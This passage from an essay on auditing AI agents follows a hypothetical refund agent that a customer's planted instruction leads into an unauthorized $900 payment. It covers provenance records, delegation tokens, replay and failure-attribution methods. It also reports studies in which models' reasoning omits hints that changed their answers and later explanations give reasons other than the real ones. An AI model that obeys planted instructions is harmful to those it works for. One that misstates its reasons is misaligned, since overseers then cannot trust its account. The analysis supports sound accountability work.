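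In the refund case, an auditor could use the same search to trace the $900 payment back to the prompt and find the sentence the customer had planted in it. The retailer's five-line log did not contain that sentence.

The evidence for PROV-AGENT is preliminary. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished, so Souza and colleagues used a workflow that imitated it. They show that five kinds of question can be answered in principle, but do not measure how much the recording slows a system or how often it misses something. They also controlled nearly all of the systems involved, except the language model, which ran on an outside company's servers and for which the graph records only inputs and outputs. A retailer would have the same problem with its fraud score.

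### Using information and being influenced by it

Souza and colleagues write that a user can trace a faulty decision backwards to find its cause. This goes further than the W3C standard they built on. W3C says that a chain of use and production is necessary for one thing to derive from another, but "not sufficient". It gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint while making a picture but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. W3C leaves open how to establish that one thing influenced another.

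The refund agent had the message, the order record and the fraud score in its context, so the graph records all three as used, but the agent may have ignored the score. *ProvenAI* (2026) draws the same distinction for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, separating the documents a system nominally used from those its answer was sensitive to. To find out whether the fraud score affected the decision, an engineer would have to rerun the agent with a different score and see whether the decision changes.

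This objection is correct, but the graph is still useful. If the record is complete, an auditor can rule out any information that the graph does not show reaching the agent. If the graph shows three inputs, the auditor can test those three, whereas an auditor with only a list of events may not know where to begin.

### Records from before and after the decision

Even a perfect graph of that afternoon would not show why the retailer launched an agent with an unlimited payment tool. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that companies should keep records of the whole process around an automated decision, from the first proposal to any later investigation. They call this reviewability.

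The idea comes from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. Judges generally ask whether an official reached a decision properly, not whether the judges would have made the same one. For example, an official must consider all the relevant information and no irrelevant information. A court can often check this from the inputs, without understanding how the official or a model processed them. Cobbe and colleagues borrow the view that a decision is a process with several points at which someone can examine it, but they do not want to hold private companies to the legal standards for government.

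| Stage | What it covers | Possible records in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Purpose, risk assessment, procurement | Why the retailer wanted an agent, and whether the contract lets it audit the software company |
| Model building | Data, training, testing | Whether anyone tested the agent with planted instructions |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | The prompt, the payment and any attempt to recover the money |
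| Investigation | Audits, disclosures | Who examined the refund, what they found and whom they told |

Kroll's broad version of traceability also includes design decisions. In their account of reviewability, Cobbe and colleagues give more attention to procurement, which matters for a retailer that bought its agent and can't ask its own engineers how it works. They also insist that companies record what happens in practice. The retailer's manual might say that a manager checks a list of refunds every evening, but if nobody has done so since March, the manual shows only what the company intended.

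### What a delegation token proves

In PROV, "actedOnBehalfOf" is only a statement that someone entered in a record. A payment service that receives a request from an agent needs better evidence that the agent works for the retailer and has permission to spend its money.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made an early proposal to give each instance of an AI system an ID, much like the tail number that leads to an aircraft's maintenance and incident history. An instance is roughly one chat session. This matters because the refund agent may be holding hundreds of conversations at once, and a planted instruction may have taken over only one of them. An ID could also link to information such as safety tests or past incidents. If one instance started others, their IDs could point back to it.

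An ID is useful only if it is hard to fake. Chan and colleagues consider attackers who alter a genuine ID in transit, forge a new one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Digital signatures and secure connections can help against these attacks, but people still have to trust whoever issued the ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could steal IDs or use them to single out particular agents and their users.

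An ID identifies the agent, but the payment service also needs to know what it may do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, address this by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols people use when they let an app read their calendar or sign in to a website with a Google account. Their design has three tokens, which are small digital documents that another service can verify:

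- The user's ID token identifies the person who is delegating.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token, which the person signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and for how long.

Suppose a manager at the retailer signs a token that lets the refund agent pay up to $200 per order until the end of the month. The payment service checks the token before each payment, so it would refuse the $900 request whatever the customer had written. South and colleagues recommend setting limits with structured rules like this because instructions in ordinary language are too unreliable to enforce permissions by themselves. A language model can turn a manager's plain-English limits into a formal rule, but the manager should check the result.

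The token is good evidence that a particular person gave a particular agent a particular permission. It doesn't show what the agent then did or why, and recording the agent's actions requires a separate log. If the planted instruction had been for $180, the request would have been within the limit and the token would have looked valid. The signature also doesn't show that the manager read the rule carefully or had the company's authority to approve it. The limit works only if the payment service enforces it.

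Tokens matter most when one company's agent acts on another company's systems. A customer who deals with a firm's own chatbot may not need one. In a case discussed by South and colleagues, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, but lost because the chatbot was part of its own service. By contrast, a payment service that receives requests from thousands of unfamiliar agents cannot tell who is behind each one. The common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other do not solve this problem on their own. Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, write that such protocols still need to be accompanied by agreed rules for delegation and evidence of compliance.

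### Harms from combinations

The loss came from combining the parts of the refund system, each of which might have passed its own test. The fraud score could have been accurate, since the customer had no history of fraud. The language model followed instructions in its context, and the payment tool paid what the agent requested.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument on harms of this sort. It concludes that testing components separately is not enough and that companies need provenance across an agent's whole life, from design through deployment to its gradual effects on users. It calls for a record that measures each party's contribution, supports claims about who is responsible, and is available early enough for someone to stop the agent. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about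 privacy, where harm can arise when several processes interact, even if no system reveals a complete personal record.

Hu and colleagues define the contribution of a party *p* to a harm *ω* as:

*κ*(*p*, *ω*, *τ*) = Pr[*ω* | *τ*] − Pr[*ω* | *τ₋ₚ*]

Here *τ* is the agent's trajectory and *τ₋ₚ* is the same trajectory with that party's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. Suppose the refund agent had a 90% chance of making the bad payment. If either the software company or the retailer had put a limit on the payment tool, the chance would have been zero. Each firm's contribution is then 0.9, and the two contributions add up to 1.8.

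These contributions are therefore not shares of responsibility. To calculate shares, Hu and colleagues count only the parties that could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and assign any remainder to institutions, such as standards bodies, that could have closed the gap. Because they define the institutional share as this remainder, the formula does not settle how large it should be. They also let each industry choose how to weight legal, moral and professional duties. They expect firms to argue about the weights, but respond that the disagreement would at least be in the open.

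They acknowledge that *κ* is a "theoretical anchor" that nobody can observe directly. As evidence that it can be estimated, they trained monitors to predict during a run whether an agent would fail. The monitors did much better than chance on four sets of test tasks. On web-browsing tasks, one warning sign was a badly aimed search, which appeared on average a quarter of the way through.

Predicting a failure is useful for stopping an agent in time, but it does not identify who contributed to the failure. Hu and colleagues attribute the badly aimed search to the developer of the agent's add-on, who had not set proper boundaries for searching. The monitor's data does not show that the developer was responsible, and a vague request from the user could equally have caused the problem.

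Hu and colleagues are right that records of single components can miss harms that arise from combinations of components. But they go too far in claiming that provenance across the whole lifecycle is the only viable basis for assigning responsibility. The retailer's board, for example, can ask why the payment tool had no limit without estimating *κ*.

### Cost, trade secrets and incentives

Provenance is expensive to collect in full. Singh and colleagues describe two ways to collect it. Programmers can write the recording into each application, which captures only what they thought to record, or the underlying platform can record every flow of data, which can produce an enormous and confusing archive. Hu and colleagues respond to the worry about cost by arguing that companies are slow to adopt agents because they don't trust them, so better records would speed up adoption. But they also cite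 a PwC survey in which 79% of senior executives said their companies were already adopting agents, which suggests that many firms go ahead without such records.

Cobbe and colleagues suggest a better approach, which is to record less. They warn that keeping everything creates privacy risks and can overwhelm reviewers. A company should instead work out who is likely to demand an account and what information they would need. This makes record-keeping considerably cheaper, but a company can guess wrong and leave out a detail that proves essential to a later investigation.

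Trade secrets are a harder problem. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian who could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rental subsidy, because the system belonged to an outside supplier and was protected intellectual property. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that suppliers issue signed statements about a product's dependencies, which other companies' software could check without seeing proprietary details. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes a similar idea, a machine-readable list of a model's components and training data.

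Such a statement would let the fraud-score company tell the retailer which model version produced the score of 12 without revealing how the model works. That would help if the company later announced that this version was faulty. The retailer still could not check whether 12 was the right score, since a signature proves who made a statement but not that it is true. Somebody would have to inspect the supplier to check the score, and the retailer's contract could name an independent auditor to do so in confidence. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that engineering alone cannot settle how to balance accountability against confidentiality, because the choice depends on value judgments.

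The fraud-score company may also see no reason to cooperate. It would pay for the records, while most of the benefit would go to its customers and to investigators who might use the records against it. Hu and colleagues make this argument about testing combinations of components. Everyone gains from the tests, but each firm bears its own costs, so without a legal requirement it is rational for each to do nothing.

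Singh and colleagues point out that provenance can also clear a company by showing that it acted properly. This encourages careful firms to keep records but discourages careless ones. They also suggest that companies demand visibility in their contracts. A large retailer might succeed, but a small one would probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Regulation, which Hu and colleagues favour, is therefore the more dependable way to get reluctant firms to share their records.

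Without such a rule, the retailer can still record exactly what it sent to the fraud-score company, what it received and the reference number for the exchange. A court or regulator with the power to demand the other company's records would then know which ones to ask for.

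## Rerunning a probabilistic decision and finding its cause

The provenance graph of the $900 refund shows that the agent had the customer's message, the order record and the fraud score when it decided to pay. To find out which of them mattered, an engineer would have to change one of them and run the agent again. Premise 3 of the argument about agents includes the objection that this won't work, because the agent draws its actions from a probability distribution and may not pay the second time. An exact rerun is hard to get, but engineers can control more of the variation than this objection implies, and investigators can often learn what they need without one.

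### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

Here *zᵢ* is the score of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much of a chance the lower-scoring tokens get. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy example of a support agent that is handling a refund and has four possible next tokens:

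| Next token | Score | Probability at *T* = 0.5 | At *T* = 1 | At *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask the customer to clarify | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1 to choose a token. At a temperature of 1, any number below 0.637 makes the agent look up the order, and a number between 0.637 and 0.839 makes it escalate the case. With a draw of 0.7, the agent would escalate the case at a temperature of 1 but look up the order at a temperature of 0.5. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so most software instead takes the highest-scoring token every time.

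An algorithm generates the random numbers from a starting value, called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the retailer ran the same model on the same context with the same seed, and the arithmetic came out identically, the agent would choose the same tokens again. Hydari and Iqbal therefore warn against treating "stochastic" as another word for "unrepeatable". Some commercial model services let customers set a seed, but they may promise only their best effort to reproduce an output.

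### Why outputs differ even at temperature zero

Reusing the seed is not enough because the arithmetic does not always give the same result. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order in which they add them can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but if it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

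Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the order of addition varies mainly because of how servers group requests. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which slightly changes the scores and can reverse the ranking of two tokens that are almost tied. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish their work unpredictably, but when the AI company multiplied the same two matrices on a graphics chip a thousand times, it got exactly the same answer each time.

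The refund agent's reply can therefore depend on how many other people were using the same model at 14:02, even though the agent receives none of their text.

Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 replies included 80 different versions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The company then replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. After this change, all 1,000 replies were identical.

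This makes the model slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first repeatable version, which the company improved to 42. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes two later ways to reduce the slowdown. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, cut the overhead to about 34%. Another project, LLM-42, generates text in the ordinary way, then checks the replies that need to be repeatable and redoes any part that fails. Its overhead depends on what share of the traffic must be repeatable, so a company could reserve it for agents that handle money.

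The retailer can't install any of this itself, because another firm runs the model. Even a repeatable system can give different results when the chip or software version changes. Providers also currently differ widely in how consistently their models reproduce outputs. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, found a 5.8-fold variation across nine models from seven providers.

### How small differences compound

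Each token becomes part of the context for the next one, and each action affects what the agent sees afterwards. Suppose that a task involves 200 choices, and that each has a 0.99 probability of coming out the same way again as long as all the earlier ones have. The probability of repeating the whole trajectory is:

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

An agent that repeats each choice 99% of the time would repeat the full task only about 13% of the time. That would rise to about 82% if it repeated each choice 99.9% of the time.

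But the 13% counts every difference as a failure, including harmless ones. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct, and the retailer would not care if a rerun worded the confirmation differently. Yet a difference of a few tokens can matter a great deal, as in Hydari and Iqbal's example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. An investigator should therefore compare the actions and the outcome rather than the text. The chance that the agent pays again may be much higher or lower than the chance that it repeats itself word for word.

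### Reading back a run and deriving it again

"Replay" can refer to two procedures. In the first, an engineer feeds the model's stored replies and the tools' stored results into the agent's software, without running the model. The agent requests the same $900 payment every time because the decision to pay is already in the record, so the model's randomness has no effect. This helps test the ordinary code around the model. For instance, the engineer could add the missing limit to the payment tool and confirm that it now refuses the recorded request.

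In the second procedure, the engineer sends the recorded context to the model again and lets it make a new decision. Only this procedure can show whether the agent would pay again. It is harder to set up because the order database, the clock and the fraud score all have to match their state that afternoon. The payment tool also has to be simulated, or the retailer will lose another $900 each time the agent pays. If the software company demonstrates a perfect replay, the retailer should ask which procedure it used, since even a perfect read-back doesn't show why the model decided to pay.

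The second procedure is easy to get wrong without noticing. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 snapshots of a simulated environment partway through a task and restored each one five times. Fixed rules chose the actions, so no language model added variation. The environment's tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one version and 20% in the other. Without a fixed seed, the five copies differed from one another in 17 of the 24 cases at the lower failure rate and in 22 at the higher one. When every copy started from the same seed as the original run, the five always behaved identically but still differed from the original in 9 cases at the lower rate and 20 at the higher one.

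The snapshots had left out the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the tools failed at different moments. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, every copy matched the original. The final result had been the same all along, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. Engineers have to compare a replay with the original run to know whether it is faithful, because replays can agree with each other and still all be wrong.

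When an exact rerun is impossible, the retailer can run the agent many times from the same context and count how often it pays. If it pays in 60 runs out of 100, the planted sentence is a reliable trick. If it pays in none, the trick may still work occasionally, because an agent that pays 3% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of getting through 100 runs without a payment. A 3% rate is a small risk for one customer's message, but a large one if thousands of people try the same trick.

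### Reading the log to find the cause

How often the agent pays does not show which step went wrong. In the refund case, the agent decided to pay at step 4 and sent the money at step 5, so an engineer who wanted to improve the agent's decisions would fix the wrong thing by blaming the payment call. The easiest way to find the faulty step is to have a person or a language model read the log and pick one.

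Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a test of this called Who&When. It contains 184 failed tasks from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In symbols, let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if trajectory *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let *τ*⁽ᵗ⁾ be the trajectory after someone corrects step *t*. The decisive step is the earliest *t* for which:

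*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same steps. Their best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but their best for naming the step was right only 14.2% of the time. The step figure averages results from short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the task. Picking a step at random would score about 19% on the short logs and 4% on the long ones. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) later showed that always blaming the longest step scores 18% to 19% on both kinds of log.

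Results have improved since then. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) describes a method that traces the handoffs between agents backwards from the final result, so that the model reads the relevant steps together. When the model was given the correct answer to each task, the method found the right step in about 47% of the Who&When cases. The best 2025 method under the same condition scored about 20% across all 184 cases. On a newer set of 1,140 logs that average 156 steps, and without the correct answers, the *CoLFA* method was right 23.6% of the time.

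Better models alone have not solved the problem. When Luo and colleagues gave the whole log to Claude Sonnet 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, it found the right step in 3.5% of the longer Who&When cases. With their own method, the same model found it in 33%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also found that accuracy on the test does not rise consistently with a model's size or capability.

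These models are much better at naming the agent at fault than the step. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in about 60% of the longer cases but the right step in only 7%. If each agent came from a different supplier, a retailer using these models might complain to the right supplier about the wrong step, and the supplier could easily rebut the complaint.

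The low scores are partly due to the question itself. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels, despite spending about 84 hours on them in total. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the origin, the earliest point at which a run went off course in a way that led to the failure. In the refund case, the origin is arguably step 1, when the agent took in the planted sentence, while the decisive step is the decision in step 4.

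A newer test, Who&When Pro, has more reliable labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), the researchers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed, so they know which error caused each failure. *DeFA* (2026) notes, though, that some of these cases have more than one acceptable answer.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to looking for causes in finished logs, because a reader cannot tell a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. In one set of attacks on agents, the malicious text had reached the agent in a response from an online service in 84.9% of the successful attacks. But 84.6% of the labelled test tasks used that channel, so the first figure does not show that it is the most dangerous one. They want anyone who blames a step in an agent's history to change that step, continue the run and report what happens, or to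 use a method validated in this way.

### Changing one step and running forward

Shah's program, Causal Agent Replay, reruns an agent's decisions to look for the cause of a bad outcome. For each step, it keeps everything before that step as recorded, has the same model choose the step again, and lets the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times, compares the share of bad outcomes with the recorded outcome, and gives a margin of error for each result.

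Suppose the retailer does this 100 times for each of three steps:

| Step chosen again | Runs that paid $900 | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Look up the order | 60 | −0.40 |
| 4. Decide on the refund | 60 | −0.40 |
| 5. Call the payment tool | 100 | 0 |

Looking up the order appears to matter as much as deciding to pay because rerunning from that step makes the agent make every later choice again, including the decision in step 4. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero. In the table, this is step 4, the last point at which choosing again could still have saved the money.

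The method works only if the agent's behavior varies between runs. If the planted sentence worked every time, the agent would pay in all 100 runs, whichever step the retailer redrew, and every effect would be zero. Mahale points out that such a zero is not evidence that a step had no influence, because the redraw never changed anything. The retailer would then have to change the inputs. Shah's program can also force a different action, edit the agent's context, replace a tool's result or switch to another model. An engineer could run the test that the provenance graph could not replace by deleting the planted sentence, or changing the fraud score from 12 to 92, and seeing whether the agent still pays.

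Some failures happen only when two mistakes occur together. Neither the retailer nor the software company had limited the payment tool, and Hu and colleagues' formula gave each firm a contribution of 0.9, although the total chance of the bad payment was only 0.9. Shah handles similar cases between steps with the Shapley value, a game-theory method that adds the causes in every possible order and averages what each one contributes when added. This would give each firm 0.45, for the correct total of 0.9. But the equal split describes only the arithmetic of the two omissions, and a court might think one firm had a much stronger duty to set a limit.

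Shah tested the program on small artificial systems with known causes. In one with three steps, it correctly found the step that mattered. In another, which failed only if two steps both went wrong, it scored those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step roughly zero. These results show that the calculations work, but not how well the program would do on a real support agent, since Shah used simulated tools and left real ones with side effects for others. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add that neither Shah nor anyone else who uses this kind of method has reported measuring how often their replays match the original run.

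### A four-step example with a known cause

Mahale built an even simpler example to see what the estimates mean. It has four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1:

- Step 0 is a coin toss that affects nothing.
- Step 1 retrieves some information and is also a coin toss. It is the decisive step.
- Step 2 is another coin toss that affects nothing.
- Step 3 is a tool call that copies the result of step 1 with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise reverses it.

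The outcome is the average of steps 1 and 3. In the recorded run the steps came out as 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1. Mahale then calculated the effect of redrawing each step in several ways:

| Step | Role | Later steps use fresh randomness | Later steps reuse the recorded randomness | Direct effect | Effect through later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inert | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Decisive | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
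| 2 | Inert | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Carries out the action | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

The first column of effects corresponds to Shah's way of running forward. Redrawing step 0 also gives step 1 a new coin toss, so the outcome averages 0.5 instead of 1. Redrawing step 1 directly has the same result. The inert step and the decisive step therefore both get −0.50, and Mahale proves that the two effects are equal whatever happened in the recorded run. More reruns would not separate them, so Shah needs an extra rule for choosing between steps.

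In the second column, the later steps keep the random numbers they had in the recorded run. Redrawing step 0 now leaves step 1, and therefore the outcome, unchanged. Redrawing step 1 gives a 0 half the time, which step 3 copies, so the outcome falls to 0. The average outcome is again 0.5, so step 1 keeps its −0.50. Both inert steps drop to exactly zero.

The last two columns split this effect into two parts. To find the direct effect of step 1, Mahale redraws that step but holds step 3 at its recorded value of 1. Half the time the outcome is then 1, and half the time it is 0.5. The average is 0.75, which gives a direct effect of −0.25. The other −0.25 comes from step 1's influence on step 3.

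The second method can also fail. In about one recorded run in ten, step 3 reverses step 1, turning a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The outcome is 0.5 either way, so redrawing step 1 has an effect of exactly zero, even though step 1's direct effect is 0.25 in size. The effects cancel exactly only because the two steps have equal weight in the outcome, which Mahale deliberately kept as the worst case. The method always gives zero to an inert step, but it can also give zero to a step that isn't inert.

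Mahale also compared two rules for identifying the cause, using 60 recorded runs. Shah's rule identified step 3 every time. The other rule selects the step with the largest effect when later steps reuse the recorded randomness. It identified step 1 in 52 runs and agreed with Shah's rule in the other eight.

Both rules are valid. Shah's finds the point after which the outcome was settled, and the other finds the step whose choice made the most difference. An engineer deciding where to put a last safety check might want the first, and one trying to improve the agent's judgment might want the second. In a dispute, however, each company could pick the rule that put the blame on the other company. An expert who tells a court that a step "caused" the payment should therefore have to say which question they were answering, and should preferably have chosen it before seeing the result.

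All of these numbers come from examples that Mahale constructed. Mahale also designed an experiment to test whether the features that monitoring tools highlight, such as a step's duration or the length of its output, point to the steps that cause the outcome. The experiment needed a live system in a regulated business. None was available, so Mahale published the plan without running it. Nobody knows how often a real agent would produce the misleading zeros or the disagreement between rules.

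Reusing the randomness is also much harder with a language model than with coin tosses. Once a redrawn step changes the context, the probabilities of the next tokens shift, and the same random number may select a different token. Mahale simulated cases in which 18% of the probability had moved from some tokens to others. The best possible method kept the same token 82% of the time. Simply reusing the random number kept it 63% of the time in the most favourable case and less than 1% of the time in the worst, which had a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The best method works only if someone has saved the original probabilities.

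### What the log must hold

Mahale turns these results into a list of twelve recording requirements. The following table covers the ones needed to rerun a step:

| What to record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The order of the steps, and which step supplied each input | To know what to keep fixed before the step under test |
| The type of each step | Because choosing a model's reply again is different from calling a tool again |
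| Every input and output, or a hash with the content stored elsewhere | To have something to change and something to compare with |
| A fixed rule for judging the outcome, without a language model | So that the judge adds no variation of its own |
| The key that generated each random choice | To reuse the same randomness in later steps |
| The probabilities of the possible tokens | To keep later choices as close as possible to the original |
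| The versions of the model, software and chip, and whether batch size affects results | To separate a change in the agent from a change in the servers |
| Which tools are safe to run again | To avoid making a second real payment |
| What each tool read from outside, and when | To test the agent in the same circumstances |

The remaining requirements concern how long companies keep the records, how they link records held by different firms, and how they report the results. Six of the twelve requirements add little overhead because they change the log's format, not its size. The random key adds none if the developer includes it from the start, but nobody can add it afterwards. Saving the probabilities adds the most overhead, and a company that skips it can still analyse causes, with wider margins of error. Mahale has not tested the list on a working system.

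Current EU law does not require records this detailed, and Mahale accepts that even the right to an explanation in Article 86 does not call for this kind of analysis. The retailer would also struggle to get some of these records, because the random key, the token probabilities and the batch information are on the model developer's servers. And the retailer cannot test the planted sentence if it has already deleted the customer's message.

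However, the retailer can find out a lot without the full list. Suppose it has the complete context from that afternoon, a simulated payment tool and access to the same version of the model. It runs the agent 200 times with the customer's original message and 200 times with the planted sentence removed. If the agent pays in 140 of the first group and two of the second, the sentence clearly causes such payments. This doesn't strictly prove that the sentence caused the payment at 14:02:16, because the agent occasionally pays without it, but few boards or auditors would need more. The full list becomes important when the cause is less obvious, or when several companies have reason to dispute it.

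Reruns are therefore more useful than Premise 3 implies. Engineers usually can't repeat an agent's decision exactly, but they can measure how often the agent makes it and which inputs change it, if somebody saved the inputs and the model is still available.

### Could anyone rerun the clerk?

Nobody can rerun a human decision either. If an auditor gave the clerk the same letter again, the clerk would remember it and know that someone was watching. The clerk might also have refused the refund on a less busy afternoon. Auditors still hold clerks accountable by comparing the payment with the form and the policy, and by asking the clerk about it.

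Experts who study agents' failures are not perfectly consistent. When Zhang and colleagues' three annotators voted on each other's uncertain labels, they disagreed about some and had to discuss them to reach a consensus. Labelling logs differs from approving refunds, so this does not show how often a clerk would decide the same case differently. But it would be strange to demand perfect repeatability from an agent when the people checking its work are inconsistent too.

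The objection is right that accountability does not require exact repeatability. In one respect, the agent is easier to investigate than the clerk, because an engineer can start 200 copies of it from the same context, none of which remembers the others, and change one sentence at a time.

Two differences still count against the agent. The clerk can say what they were thinking, while the value of an agent's own explanation is a separate question. The agent also repeats its weaknesses on a much larger scale. A clerk who falls for a planted instruction will probably be more careful next time, but an agent with a 60% chance of falling for it has the same chance in every conversation until someone changes the system. A retailer therefore has more reason to test its agent than to test any one clerk.

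The retailer can rerun the decision only while the same model exists. A developer may update or withdraw a model within months, and testing the new version may reveal little about why the old one paid. The retailer could ask its supplier to keep each version available for as long as customers can complain about its decisions.

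## Whether an agent's stated reasons count as an account

A forum that asks for an account wants reasons, and an agent can always supply some. Suppose the retailer's auditor asks the refund agent why it paid $900. The agent replies that the order arrived late and that it paid under the goodwill policy. The reply sounds reasonable but leaves out the instruction the customer planted in the message.

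### Reasoning, explanation and process

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. In the refund case, the agent might write that the customer is upset, the fraud score is low and the goodwill policy covers late orders. This text can influence the payment that follows.

When an auditor later asks about a decision, the model writes a new explanation from whatever context the software supplies. That context may no longer include the earlier reasoning, and a second request may produce a different explanation.

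The computation inside the model produced the payment, and neither what the agent wrote before paying nor what it wrote afterward is a recording of that computation. The agent cited only the goodwill policy both times, but reruns might show that the planted sentence causes most payments of this kind.

Researchers call stated reasons "faithful" if they match the process that produced the answer. The goodwill explanation is unfaithful even if the policy exists and covers late orders.

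### Does written reasoning reveal what drove an answer?

Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning cites the hint.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in those tests, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. When further training led a model to exploit the hints more often, its reasoning acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

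Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged it in about 70% of them. The rate ran from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and it also depended on the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
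| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These figures don't show that models became more open within a year. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the developer may have updated the model. A second way of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave 83% overall instead of 70%. In both studies, reasoning often omitted something that changed the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions without planted hints.

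A mention of the hint doesn't prove that the hint influenced the answer, either. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) examined Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, using a probe meant to detect the hint's influence inside the model. The model's reasoning mentioned the hint in about two-thirds of cases, including many in which the probe found no reliance on it.

In most of these experiments the hint is in the user's message, but agents also read emails, files and database entries that their tools fetch. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a person's preferences, such as their politics, and checked whether the reasoning included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. For every model, this was less common when the same text came through a tool than when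 it was in the user's message.

Gema and colleagues also told the models to say where their information came from and how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between the two channels for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became worse at reporting the influence of user messages. The experiment tested preferences, not planted instructions, but it suggests that the retailer can rely less on the agent's reasoning to reveal the customer's trick if the trick reaches the agent through a stored order note.

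### Asking the agent afterwards

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested later explanations by inserting a sentence into the model's own reasoning. They asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Albert Einstein. They then inserted a reason to leave Einstein out. In the extreme version the reason was hatred of humans, and in the plausible version it was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. The models usually dropped him from the list. When the researchers asked why he was missing, the models often gave some other reason:

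| Model | Gave the inserted reason, extreme version | Plausible version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |
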